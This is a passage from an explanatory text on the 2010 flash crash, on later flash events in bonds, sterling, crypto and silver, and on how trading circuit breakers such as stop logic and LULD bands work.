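
Firms also had to worry about which trades the exchanges would cancel afterwards. Suppose a firm buys 1,000 shares at $10 in the middle of a crash and sells them at $30 a minute later. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm has sold 1,000 shares that it doesn't own. It may have to buy them at $40, losing $10,000 instead of making $20,000. This uncertainty can make firms less willing to trade.

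Firms called internalizers often fill small investors' orders from their own holdings, so those orders never reach an exchange. Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, writes that on 6 May these firms stopped risking their own money on some of the orders and began sending them to the exchanges, which were already short of buyers.

Falling prices had also triggered many investors' stop-loss orders, which then sold at the best price available, however bad. In some shares the best remaining bid was a stub quote, a placeholder at an absurd price, such as one cent. Firms with a formal duty to quote both a buying and a selling price used stub quotes to meet that duty when they didn't want to trade.

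Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50. An investor who sold 100 shares at the lowest price would have received $1 for shares worth nearly $4,000 minutes earlier. Stub quotes on the selling side were just as extreme, and Apple shares briefly traded at almost $100,000.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled these trades. About 70% of the securities that fell this far were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments but trade like a single share. A firm that posts offers in such a fund usually protects itself by trading the shares in the basket. The CFTC and SEC suggest that some firms may have withdrawn because they could no longer do this.

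The futures market had no penny trades. According to CME Group, its system automatically attached a price limit to stop-loss orders (3 index points for the E-mini), so an order could not sell below its limit. CME did not have to cancel any trades in its share-index futures.

### Safeguards that nobody had coordinated

The stock exchanges had safeguards too, but each had its own. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slows trading in a share when the price moves too sharply, so that more buyers and sellers have time to arrive. On 6 May it slowed trading in many shares while other exchanges kept trading them at full speed.

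In their preliminary report, the CFTC and SEC set out two views of the NYSE's trading slow-downs. Some people thought the slow-downs had made the fall worse, because orders that needed an immediate trade went to other exchanges, where there were fewer buyers, and missed the buyers waiting at the NYSE. Others thought the slow-downs had worked as intended by building up new bids, which then absorbed some of the selling.

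CME Group took the first view and gave times for three companies:

| Company | NYSE slows trading | Lowest price | Time of lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble | 2:45:52 | $39.37 | 2:47:15 |
| Accenture | 2:46:10 | $0.01 | 2:47:54 |
| 3M | 2:50:36 | $67.98 | 2:45:47 |

Procter & Gamble and Accenture reached their lows after the NYSE had slowed trading, which fits the argument. But 3M hit its low almost five minutes before its slow-down, so the slow-down can't have caused it. Even for the other two, the order of events doesn't prove that the slow-downs caused the lows, because the NYSE was slowing trading in the shares that were already falling fast. CME also had an interest in blaming the stock exchanges, since the crash had started in its own market.

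Exchanges normally have to send orders on to another exchange that has a better price. Under another safeguard, called self-help, they may stop sending orders to an exchange that repeatedly takes more than a second to respond. Shortly before 2:40, two exchanges declared self-help against NYSE Arca, a sister exchange of the NYSE and the main listing exchange for almost all exchange-traded funds. Some people told the regulators that this had cut off a large group of buyers. The preliminary report presents this only as a possible reason why exchange-traded funds were affected so badly.

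Both safeguards make sense for a single exchange. The five-second pause in Chicago was simpler to apply because all E-minis trade in one order book, so traders could not avoid the pause by sending orders for the same contract elsewhere. A halt for all US stock exchanges existed, but it required the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies to fall by at least 10%, and the Dow fell by only about 9%. In June 2010 the exchanges began testing automatic halts for individual stocks.

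### What the fast traders did

Many people blamed high-frequency traders. In a June 2010 survey, over 80% of US financial advisers saw "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as the main contributor to the day's swings.

Kirilenko and colleagues were able to check this because they worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors and had access to its audit trail, a record of who traded what and when. It covered more than 15,000 accounts from 3 to 6 May. The researchers had no list of high-frequency traders, so they looked for accounts that bought and sold all day but never held much, and picked out the 16 busiest. They called the other accounts of this kind market makers. "Fundamental" buyers and sellers were accounts that ended the day having mostly bought or mostly sold, and "opportunistic" traders were most of the rest. The table shows what each group did between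 2:32 and the pause:

| Group | Contracts sold | Contracts bought | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental sellers | 94,101 | 10,502 | −83,599 |
| Fundamental buyers | 28,694 | 78,359 | +49,665 |
| Opportunistic traders | 189,790 | 221,236 | +31,446 |
| High-frequency traders | 152,436 | 153,804 | +1,368 |
| Market makers | 32,489 | 33,694 | +1,205 |
| Small traders | 1,032 | 947 | −85 |

Fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. Opportunistic traders took most of the difference, but only at much lower prices. High-frequency traders and market makers took less than a tenth, although they did over a third of the trading. Their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts during the four days. They could never have absorbed a sale of 75,000, but a seller who judged the market by its volume could easily have missed that.

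To find out whether the fast traders behaved differently in the crash, Kirilenko and colleagues related the change in their holdings each second to recent prices:

Δ*y*(*t*) = *α* + *φ*Δ*y*(*t* − 1) + *δy*(*t* − 1) + *β*₀Δ*p*(*t*) + *β*₁Δ*p*(*t* − 1) + … + *β*₂₀Δ*p*(*t* − 20) + *ε*(*t*)

*y* is the number of contracts held, *p* is the price in steps of a quarter of an index point, and Δ means the change over one second. *δ* measures how fast the traders reduced their holdings, and the *β*s measure how they responded to price changes over the last 20 seconds. On 3–5 May, according to the 2014 version, *δ* was −0.005, so they shed about 0.5% of their holdings each second. *β*₀ was 32, so they bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one step than in a second when it didn't move.

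The researchers then let all 24 coefficients take different values during the fall. Only one changed significantly, which is about what chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold. Market makers' coefficients, by contrast, did change.

This is weaker evidence of unchanged behaviour than it sounds. The equation accounts for only about 2% of the second-by-second variation in high-frequency traders' holdings, so their behaviour could have changed in ways that it would miss. The 2014 version also reports a significant change. The traders' share of the selling that used up the last bids at the old price, just before a price drop, fell from 55% on the earlier days to 39% on 6 May.

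Fast traders' normal behaviour could still make a fall worse. Kirilenko and colleagues give an example in which buyers want just 100 more contracts at 1,000.00 points. Fast traders sell them those 100 contracts before anybody else can, then offer to buy 100 at the next price down, 999.75. If the selling continues, they buy their contracts back a quarter of a point lower and share a profit of $1,250. If the selling stops, they can usually buy back at 1,000.00 and lose nothing. In a calm market, this moves the price a few milliseconds earlier than it would have anyway. When everybody is selling, it speeds up the fall, which makes slower traders less willing to buy.

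In 2014 Kirilenko and colleagues drew a causal conclusion from this, writing that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The abstract of the 2017 journal version says only that these traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell, and Kirilenko and colleagues warn against reading cause and effect into the equation. The later wording is safer, but the two statements are compatible, because traders can add to a crash by trading as they do every day.

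Outsiders have had little chance to check these results because the data are confidential and the CFTC stopped giving academics access after the first version came out. The official report does not independently confirm the results, since its account of the E-mini market drew partly on the same analysis.

### Whether the big sale was to blame

In the official account, the fund's sale set off the crash in a market already short of buyers. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", but he too described the sale as the moment when the markets went into shock.

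Some critics doubted that a sale of 75,000 contracts could have had such an effect, since it was only about 3% of what traders exchanged on an ordinary day that week. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* compares the sale with large orders that institutions routinely carry out, adjusting for each market's liquidity, and finds that it was unusually large and could have caused a crash. But the same fund had carried out hedges of similar size before, according to the CFTC and SEC, so size can't be the whole explanation. Other investors were selling heavily too. The 35,000 contracts the fund sold before the pause made up less than 40% of what fundamental sellers sold in that time.

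Sources also disagree about how crude the program was. Flood, in *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade*, questioned the official description of a simplistic algorithm that ignored price changes, and aiCIO mentioned a price below which the program would not sell. If the program had such a limit, "without regard to price" is an exaggeration, though the limit was evidently too low to stop the selling that afternoon.

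Nanex, a market data supplier, went further. Its chief executive, Eric Hunsader, called the fund's algorithm a red herring in Euromoney's *Securities trading*. Nanex argued that the program only placed offers and waited for buyers to accept them. Such a program would have pushed the price down much less, because a seller who waits doesn't use up the bids in the order book. Menkveld and Yueshen, two finance researchers, obtained the fund's trading data and found otherwise. Kirilenko and colleagues report that half of the sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders, which do use up bids. Nanex's claim that the program only placed offers is therefore wrong, but the program was still less aggressive than one that sold at any price.

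In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen focus on the links between markets rather than the sale. Normally a large seller of E-minis can reach buyers in other markets, because arbitrageurs buy the contracts and sell the matching shares elsewhere. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller has only the buyers in the E-mini market, and the price has to fall much further to attract enough of them. According to an INSEAD Knowledge article summarising the evidence, prices for the same asset diverged across exchanges just before the crash, and the shares in which this happened first were also the first to crash.

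This seems to conflict with the official account, in which arbitrageurs carried the selling from the futures market to the share market. Both could be true if arbitrage spread the pressure at first and then broke down shortly before the worst of the fall. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. Prices might also have diverged because the crash was already beginning, or because some of the data were late.

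### The case against Navinder Sarao

When the final report came out, WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* quoted an analyst who said there had been "no market manipulation". In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house, and the US government accused him of contributing to the crash.

Sarao was accused of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anybody accepts them. A large batch of sell orders can make it look as though many people want to sell. Other traders may then lower their prices, and the spoofer can buy cheaply, cancel the orders and sell once the price recovers. Sarao placed large sell orders some way above the current price, so buyers were unlikely to reach them.

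The US government initially charged Sarao with 22 counts. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, as Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reported, and agreed to forfeit $12.9 million. The judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to Bloomberg News' *Trader Blamed for 2010 Flash Crash Gets No Jail for Spoofing* (2020). He had already spent four months in a London jail, and prosecutors had asked for leniency.

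The plea establishes that Sarao broke the law, but not that the crash would have been avoided without him. Experts working for the government argued that a surplus of sell orders, even far from the current price, significantly affects later prices. Aldrich and colleagues tested this with the full E-mini order book, recorded to the millisecond. They found a growing surplus of sell orders far from the current price in the hour before the crash, which is consistent with spoofing. But when they examined several days, they found little or no connection between such surpluses and later prices, and any effect was tiny.

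They concluded that Sarao was very unlikely to have caused the crash, and that nobody, including him, could have foreseen such a result. They could not rule out that some trading programs reacted to his distant orders, because nobody outside the firms knows which signals the programs used. On this evidence, Sarao's orders may have added slightly to the pressure on an already fragile market. He had spoofed on many other days without a crash, which is further evidence that his orders were not sufficient to cause one.

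### How the crash does on the four tests

The crash easily meets the test of independent makers. About 250 firms processed E-mini trades for thousands of accounts between 2 and 3 p.m., and still more firms took part in the share market.

Most of the programs also worked as designed. The fund's program sold about 7% of the volume during the fall, a little under its target, as expected from a rule that lags a minute behind rising volume. Fast traders kept their holdings small, stop-loss orders triggered at their set prices, and automatic pauses protected the firms that used them. If spoofing played a part, the spoofing program also worked as designed, though its purpose was to mislead. The slow responses at NYSE Arca and the late trade reports, however, were technical faults that may have made the crash worse.

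It is harder to show that the interaction caused the harm. As Aldrich and colleagues point out, nobody can rerun the day, and researchers don't have the programs. The best evidence is that the main factors had been harmless on their own. The fund had carried out similar sales before, and the fast traders had followed much the same pattern on the three previous days. But a very large sale to a small number of nervous buyers would lower the price even if everybody traded by telephone, so some of the 5% fall in the E-mini may have been ordinary supply and demand. The penny trades are a much clearer case of interaction failure. For Accenture to trade at one cent, the usual buyers had to be absent, somebody had to have placed an order with no price limit, and there had to be a stub quote at the bottom of the order book.

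The fund could have tested its program on recordings of past trading and found nothing wrong. In a recording, the volume doesn't respond to the program's own sales, so the feedback loop is missing. A firm testing its automatic pause the same way would have seen only that the pause saved it money, because a recording doesn't show what happens when competitors pause too. The fund could still have limited its part in the crash without predicting it. If its program had stopped selling whenever the price fell by more than 2% in five minutes, most of the sale would have happened after the buyers returned.

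## Later market crashes and what set them off

The crash of 6 May 2010 was unusually large, but it was not an isolated event. *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), a report by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes a collapse of the pound as one of a series of flash events that were spreading to more kinds of market. *Anatomy of flash events* (Sinclair, 2019) lists their usual features. A price moves very fast and by at least five standard deviations, trading then becomes difficult or prices on different exchanges diverge, and the price ends up close to where it started. Usually, no news justifies the move.

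The table lists four such episodes and a slower crash from 2026:

| Date | Market | Size | Time taken | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2013 | US shares | Fall of about 1% | A few minutes | Fast reaction to false news |
| 15 October 2014 | US government bonds | Yield down 0.16 percentage points | 6 minutes | Unknown |
| 7 October 2016 | Pound against the dollar | Fall of nearly 10% | 40 seconds | A large sale, then probably an interaction failure |
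| 10 October 2025 | Cryptocurrencies | Over $19 billion of positions closed | About 30 minutes for the main fall | Real news, then an interaction failure of unknown size |
| Late January 2026 | Silver | Fall of about 30% | One day | End of a boom, probably made worse by interaction |

### The false tweet of April 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices fell by about 1% within a few minutes, briefly cutting the value of the companies in the S&P 500 by some $136 billion. The news agency and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered within minutes.

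There is no public reconstruction of who sold, as there is for the 2010 flash crash. Some trading programs read headlines and others react to falling prices, but people can sell quickly too. False news could also move prices long before trading programs were as common as they are now. In 2000, a fake press release cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*).

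The 2013 crash was mainly a fast reaction to false news. Many different firms had built the trading programs, and a program that sells on news of an attack on the president is working as intended. But each program would have sold on the tweet even if no other program had existed, and its owner could have found the weakness by testing it alone with a fake headline. Interaction may have deepened the fall, since some programs probably sold because others had, but nobody has shown by how much.

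### Bonds that jumped without a reason

The swing in US government bonds on 15 October 2014 is harder to explain. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding it until it is repaid, and the yield falls when the price rises. At 9:33 a.m. the yield on the ten-year bond was 2.02%. Just over six minutes later it was 1.86%, and after another five minutes it was back up to 1.99%. A drop of that size raises the bond's price by only about 1.4%, but this is the most liquid government bond market in the world. The yield's range for the whole day was 0.37 percentage points. It had been wider on only three days since 1998, each after a major policy announcement.

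Five US authorities investigated and published their findings in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015). Retail sales figures released at 8:30 were slightly weaker than expected. Going by past reactions, the yield should have fallen by about 0.02 points, but it fell by 0.11 in 25 minutes. Investors were already closing bets on rising interest rates, which probably added to the reaction. Neither the sales figures nor the closing of bets explains why the yield plunged and rebounded an hour later.

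The investigators looked for a big order like the one in 2010 and found none that explained the swing. No group of traders changed its holdings much during those 12 minutes, although trading volume was 6 to 10 times its usual level. The offers waiting in the order book for the ten-year bond had shrunk to about 20% of their average for that time of day.

Banks and fast trading firms had cut back in different ways. The banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for a while they offered almost no bonds for sale on the main electronic platforms. The fast firms kept the gap narrow but offered smaller amounts. Either response limits a firm's own risk, but together they left few bonds for sale just as many traders wanted to buy. Shortly before the swing, the futures exchange also processed orders more slowly than usual because traders were sending so many cancellations. The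 investigators could not tell whether the delay had mattered.

The episode looks like an interaction failure, though there is no evidence that the interaction caused the swing. Separate firms wrote the programs, the investigators reported no malfunction that explained the swing, and no firm could have tested how all the others would cut back. But without a known trigger, nobody can say which program's absence would have prevented the swing, and the staff concluded only that several conditions had probably contributed. The damage was limited, since trading never stopped and the platforms canceled no trades.

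### The pound at seven minutes past midnight

Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell by nearly 10% against the dollar in about 40 seconds, then regained most of the loss within ten minutes. In *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018) separated the effect of the selling from the effect of the missing buyers, using orders on a platform that handles 5–10% of trading between the two currencies. They used earlier trading to estimate how far a given surplus of sell orders normally moves the exchange rate. By that estimate, the selling they observed that night should have lowered the pound by between 1.03% and 2.87%.

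In the first 15 seconds the pound fell by 1.8%, well within that range, so one large sale could have started the fall. Then the offers to buy pounds almost disappeared from the platform, and the price dropped several times as far as the selling could explain. The estimate assumes that buyers behave as they do in normal times, and there may have been heavier selling on other platforms, but it suggests that most of the fall came from the lack of buyers.

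*Market Functioning* (Salmon, 2017), by a Bank of England director, summarised the BIS findings on why selling rose and buyers became scarce. Few people were trading at that hour, stop-loss orders were triggered, and both human and automated traders withdrew when the price moved unexpectedly. Some investors also sold pounds to hedge options, which can create a feedback loop. For example, a bank that has sold its customers the right to sell it pounds at $1.20 loses money as the pound falls towards and below that price. To protect itself, the bank sells pounds, and it has to sell more as the pound falls, which can push the pound down further.

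An automatic pause in sterling futures trading, intended as a safeguard, may have driven away more buyers. Some firms that trade the currency itself use the futures price to set their own offers, and they may have stopped offering to buy without it. Noss and colleagues mention this as a possible cause but found it difficult to say how much it contributed. They also mention that some of the staff on duty at that hour had lower risk limits.

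This case comes closer than the bond swing to passing the four tests. The participants were independent, and stop-loss orders, hedging programs and automatic pauses all worked as their owners intended. A bank could have simulated its own hedging but not its competitors' withdrawal. However, people also withdrew, so the failure involved human traders as well as programs.

### Forced selling in cryptocurrencies

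The crypto crash of 10 October 2025 began when President Trump announced 100% tariffs on Chinese imports. Prices fell across many markets, and in crypto the fall set off automatic selling by the exchanges.

Many crypto traders use perpetual futures, contracts that let them bet on a coin's price with far more money than they have put down. With $10,000 of collateral, a trader can hold $100,000 worth of bitcoin futures, and a 10% fall in bitcoin then wipes out the collateral. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) calls the price at which this happens the bankruptcy price. The exchange's software starts closing the position earlier, at a higher liquidation price, to avoid reaching that point. Closing a bet on a rising price means selling, which can push the price down and set off more liquidations, as with stop-loss orders.

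Exchanges liquidated over $19 billion of positions on 10 and 11 October 2025, including $3.21 billion in one minute, according to CoinGecko, a crypto data company. The true total was probably higher, because exchanges limit how many liquidations they report each second, according to a BIS institute's finding cited by Proof of Talk, an industry blog. Prices fell for about half an hour and then partly recovered. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* reports that the amount of bitcoin on offer at the best prices shrank by more than 90% on key exchanges.

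### When an exchange reads its own prices

The value of the collateral also created a feedback loop. Some traders had used USDe, a token designed to stay at $1, as collateral. SKrypto, a law firm's blog, reports that USDe fell to $0.67 on Binance, a large crypto exchange, while staying within 0.3% of $1 on two other platforms. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, notes that Binance was not yet using an outside feed to price collateral.

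Suppose a trader has deposited 10,000 USDe, has lost $2,500 on a bitcoin bet and must keep at least $5,000 in the account. With USDe at $1, the account is worth $7,500, which is above the minimum. At $0.67 it is worth $4,200, so the exchange closes the position even if bitcoin's price hasn't changed. If the exchange or the trader then sells the USDe to cover losses, its price on that exchange falls further and other accounts drop below their minimums. If the exchange had used prices from the other platforms, it would have valued the account at about $7,470.

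People disagree about how much this loop contributed to the crash. The head of OKX, a rival exchange, blamed Binance's marketing campaigns for turning an ordinary fall into a catastrophe. Binance blamed the trade-war shock, heavy borrowing and thin liquidity, according to Today On Chain's *Binance pins crypto's worst-ever liquidation day on macro risks, not exchange failure*. Both companies had a commercial interest in the answer. The timing supports Binance's account. Haseeb Qureshi, a crypto investor quoted by MEXC, argues that bitcoin hit its low about 30 minutes before USDe fell sharply on Binance. If so, USDe's fall cannot have caused the main crash, though it still hurt Binance's customers. Payment Expert (2026) reports losses of $600 million from tokens that lost their fixed value, and says Binance later announced $283 million in compensation.

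Binance's price feed, which came from its own order book, also fails the requirement that the interacting systems have independent makers. Binance owned both the feed and the software that closed positions, so it could have tested them together.

### The loop gain on one exchange

Garcia Seuma measured the loop gain of forced selling during the crash, which is rarely possible, using data from Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every trade and marks the forced ones. The loop gain is how many dollars of further forced selling each dollar of forced selling sets off by lowering the price. In the worst half hour, $100 million of forced bitcoin sales lowered the price by about 0.33%, and a fall of that size forced about $19.5 million of further sales, so the loop gain was about 0.2. At that level, an initial $100 million of forced sales grows to a total of about $124 million and then stops.

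As a check, Garcia Seuma compared the $644 million of forced sales that reached the order book in the first half hour with the total of $733 million over nearly 16 hours. That implies a gain of 0.12. But this method counts all sales in the first half hour as part of the original shock, so it misses any feedback within that time.

The gain was low partly because Hyperliquid has a backstop, a fund that takes over failing positions without selling them in the order book. It absorbed 63% of the forced sales, including $576 million of the $641 million in the worst minute. If all the forced sales had gone to the order book and moved the price as much per dollar, the gain would have been about 0.5, enough to double the original selling but well short of a runaway spiral.

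None of this measures the feedback loop between exchanges. If forced selling on one exchange lowers the price on all of them, each exchange's liquidation software may respond. In the extreme case where prices move in step everywhere, five equal exchanges with individual gains of 0.2 would have a joint gain of 1. The real figure is unknown, and Binance has stopped publishing its individual liquidations, as Garcia Seuma reports in an earlier paper, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026).

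One link between exchanges came from a safeguard called auto-deleveraging. When an exchange cannot close a losing position at an acceptable price, it may close other traders' winning positions instead. Hyperliquid closed about $2.05 billion of positions this way on 10 October, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). Suppose a trader holds $1 million of bitcoin on one exchange and has bet $1 million against bitcoin on another, so that gains and losses cancel out. If the second exchange closes the winning bet, the trader is left with unprotected bitcoin in a falling market and may have to sell it. SKrypto warns that a perfectly hedged portfolio can be liquidated this way.

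The tariff news would have lowered crypto prices on its own, but the forced selling that followed was an interaction failure. Independent exchanges applied their own published rules to independent traders, and the rules worked, but no exchange could test how its sales would affect the others. Nobody yet knows how much of the fall came from this interaction.

### Silver in January 2026

Automatic rules can also reinforce each other slowly. The price of silver doubled in 2025, rose by more than 50% in January 2026, and then fell by about 30% in a single day. *Boom and bust of the recent silver and gold rush* (2026), an analysis in the BIS's quarterly review, attributes part of the fall to leveraged funds, which promise investors a fixed multiple of silver's daily return.

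To deliver the promised multiple of silver's daily return, a leveraged fund has to adjust its holdings every day. A fund with $100 million of investors' money and a multiple of two holds $200 million of silver futures. If silver falls by 30%, the fund loses $60 million, which leaves $40 million of investors' money and $140 million of futures. The fund now needs only $80 million of futures, so it sells $60 million. In general, a fund with *E* of investors' money and a multiple of *L* trades *L*(*L* − 1) × *E* × the day's percentage price change, buying after a rise and selling after a fall.

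Exchanges meanwhile demanded more collateral from futures traders, which probably forced some of them to sell too. The funds and the exchanges had written their rules separately, and both sets worked. But a price that has risen by half in a month can fall steeply even without algorithms, and the BIS analysis doesn't show how much of the drop the rules caused. The drop was also too slow to be a flash crash, so people had time to step in.

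### Conditions that recur without a crash

Order books were thin in every flash episode where they were measured, but thin order books are much more common than crashes. The market for pounds, for example, is quiet every night around midnight in London. A thin order book can also be a symptom of a crash, because firms cut their offers when prices start to jump.

Garcia Seuma tested whether prior conditions could predict the severity of a crypto crash. If forced selling works as a simple feedback loop, a higher loop gain should mean a larger total fall. Across 157 price falls around seven crashes between 2022 and 2025, a higher estimated gain was not associated with larger amplification. The test had about a 96% chance of detecting the predicted relationship if it had existed. The amount of borrowing and the thinness of the order book were no better as predictors. For most of these events,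 he had to estimate borrowing indirectly, and he could not test a full map of traders' liquidation prices as a predictor.

Links between markets can help or harm. In October 2014, bond and futures prices moved within a few milliseconds of each other, and sellers in one market could still reach buyers in the other. When the pound crashed, the pause in futures trading may have broken such a link and removed buyers. In the crypto crash, forced selling spread through tight links from exchange to exchange, and a broken link let USDe trade at two very different prices.

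A shared trigger is easiest to see when it comes from outside the market, like the false tweet or the tariff announcement. But a falling price can also be a shared trigger, as it was in 2010, when it set off many firms' automatic pauses. The same may have happened in 2014, when investigators found no outside trigger.

### Crashes that last a second

Much smaller crashes happen often. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, counted price moves of more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds in which the price moved in only one direction over more than ten trades. In 100 heavily traded US shares, they found 526 in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, or about 5 and 15 per share. Slightly more than half were falls and the rest were rises. In 2021, 444 of the events were in American Airlines shares on a single day, when investors who had bet against certain shares were rushing to buy them back.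 Without those, the count still nearly doubled, but two separate years are not enough to establish a trend.

*Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2017) examined events from 2007 and 2008 and concluded that large market orders were the main cause of at least 60% of them. The hundreds of mini flash crashes should therefore not be treated as small versions of the 2010 crash. One trader who sells too much at once can make a price drop without other algorithms contributing. This happened on a larger scale in 2022, when a mistaken sell order by Citigroup briefly sank European share prices.

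Braun and colleagues called an order large if it caused a big jump in the best price on offer, so even a small order could count as large in a thin order book. Henrichs and colleagues found that the biggest jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading, and that the gap between buying and selling prices was already widening beforehand. They attribute the jumps to traders cancelling their offers, which leaves gaps in the order book. When an ordinary order then reaches one of these gaps, the price jumps across it.

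*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) attributes mini flash crashes to US trading rules, which protect only the best price on each exchange. A trader can send a sweep order that takes many bids from one exchange at once, and the order may use up worse and worse bids there while better second-best bids on another exchange go unused.

Cancelled offers could still be a sign of interaction if programs withdrew their offers because other programs had done so. But most of the events happened just after regular trading began or ended, when traders routinely add and remove offers. Henrichs and colleagues also think the events are too short and isolated for chain reactions to explain most of them, though they would need the full order books to be sure.

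## Circuit breakers: how trading halts work and how well

A flash crash usually ends when buyers come back, but by then many stop-loss orders have been filled at very low prices. A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses or slows activity when a measured quantity passes a threshold. On an exchange, the quantity is usually a price, and the aim is to give buyers time to arrive before more selling happens. The rule applies to everyone at once, so the exchange doesn't have to know which programs are trading or how they will react to each other.

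### What a pause changes

In the earlier order book example, one investor's stop-loss order sold 400 shares at $9.70. That triggered a second stop-loss order, set at $9.75, which sold 500 shares at $9.20.

Now suppose the exchange pauses trading before the first order sells. Traders can still send in orders, but nothing trades. Somebody who thinks the share is worth $10 notices the fall and bids $9.85 for 1,000 shares. When the pause ends, the exchange holds an auction, which combines the waiting orders and sets the single price at which the most shares can trade. The 400 shares sell at $9.85, which doesn't trigger the second stop-loss order.

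If no new buyer had arrived, the auction price would have been $9.70, the second order would have been triggered as before, and the pause would only have delayed the fall.

The auction matters as much as the pause. If the exchange had resumed trading without an auction, the 400-share sell order might have reached the order book a millisecond before the new bid and executed at $9.70 after all. Arrival order doesn't matter in an auction, so slower traders can take part. Firms that stopped trading because they no longer trusted the prices also get a new price to work from.

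### Stop logic in the futures market

Stop logic, the safeguard that paused E-mini trading for five seconds on 6 May 2010, targets stop-loss orders. Suppose the E-mini stands at 1,100 points and the permitted range is 6 points either way. A small fall has triggered stop-loss orders to sell 2,000 contracts, but buyers want only 1,500 at 1,094 or above. The last 500 would have to be sold below 1,094, so the exchange pauses trading and then reopens the market with an auction.

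The trading pause interrupts the feedback loop in which stop-loss sales trigger more stop-loss sales. Ordinary selling would not trigger the pause, however far the price fell. In 2010 the price began to recover at almost the moment trading paused, though the pause may not have been the only reason.

More recent evidence on pauses in E-mini trading is less favourable. Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, studied automatic halts immediately after economic data releases. The price changes around these halts differed systematically from those implied by other observable factors, and in most cases the futures price overshot.

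A surprising inflation figure should move prices fast, but a rule based only on price can't distinguish that move from a malfunction. The halts may not have caused all of the overshooting, since the most surprising news is the most likely to trigger a halt and might have caused an overreaction anyway.

### Price bands for single shares

The SEC approved a second design, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), as a trial in 2012 and permanently in 2019. It forbids trades in a share outside a band around the share's recent price. The website of the LULD Plan gives the formula:

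price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, the percentage is 5% for large companies and some exchange-traded funds, and 10% for most other shares. Shares that cost $3 or less have wider bands.

If a large company's share has a reference price of $25, it can trade only within 5% of that price, between $23.75 and $26.25. If the five-minute average falls to $24.80, the band stays where it is, because the reference price changes only when the new average is at least 1% away from it. If the average falls to $24.60, which is 1.6% below $25, the band moves to between $23.37 and $25.83.

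If the price drops to the lower band, so that the lowest offer to sell is $23.75 and nobody accepts it, a 15-second countdown starts. If buyers take all the offers at that price within that time, or the sellers cancel them, trading continues. Otherwise the share's main listing exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five minutes. The share then reopens with an auction on that exchange, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*.

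Because of the countdown, a one-second gap in the order book causes neither a trade at an absurd price nor a halt. The same band applies on every exchange, so sellers can't avoid it by going elsewhere, as they could when the NYSE slowed trading on its own in 2010. With a reference price of $39.98, Accenture's lower band that afternoon would have been $37.98, so nobody could have sold a share for a cent.

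The bands do little to stop a slower fall, because they move down with the price. A share that loses 1% a minute for half an hour ends up 26% lower without reaching its band.

### Halting the whole market

The third design stops trading in all US shares when the S&P 500 falls far enough below its previous close. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes the steps. The stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, wrote it with advisers from six trading and investment firms.

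Each morning, a data processor that serves all the exchanges calculates three thresholds from the previous day's close. If the index closed at 5,000, the thresholds are 4,650 (a fall of 7%), 4,350 (13%) and 4,000 (20%). From 9:30 a.m. the processor receives a new index value every second. If the index reaches 4,650 before 3:25 p.m., the processor announces the breach, and each exchange sends a halt message for every share it lists. The options exchanges also stop trading.

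After 15 minutes the listing exchanges begin their reopening auctions. Other exchanges have to wait for a share's new LULD band, which in practice comes only after its listing exchange has reopened it. A fall of 13% before 3:25 p.m. causes another 15-minute halt. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

These thresholds came from three decades of trial and error, described in an SEC order in the Federal Register (2022). The exchanges introduced the first version in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. It halted trading when the Dow fell by 250 points, which was then 12%. By 1996 share prices had risen enough that 250 points was only 4.5%.

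The exchanges raised the figure to 350 points in 1997, and that October the market reached it for the first time, with a fall of about 4.5%. After a half-hour halt, the Dow dropped another 200 points in 24 minutes and hit the second threshold, which closed the market for the rest of the day. SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were far too low, because the Dow had fallen as much on 11 earlier days since 1945.

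The exchanges then switched to percentage thresholds, the lowest at 10%. That threshold looked too high after the market fell by about 9% in the 2010 flash crash without triggering a halt. The SEC approved thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20% as a trial in 2012 and made them permanent in 2022.

The exchanges also had to choose whether to measure the market by the price of a fund such as SPY or by an index of 500 shares. The fund's price is up to date, but a few large orders can distort it. In December 2020 a burst of orders pushed SPY from about $365 to $378.46 and back to $367.50 in less than a second. The index is harder to distort, but it needs current prices for its shares.

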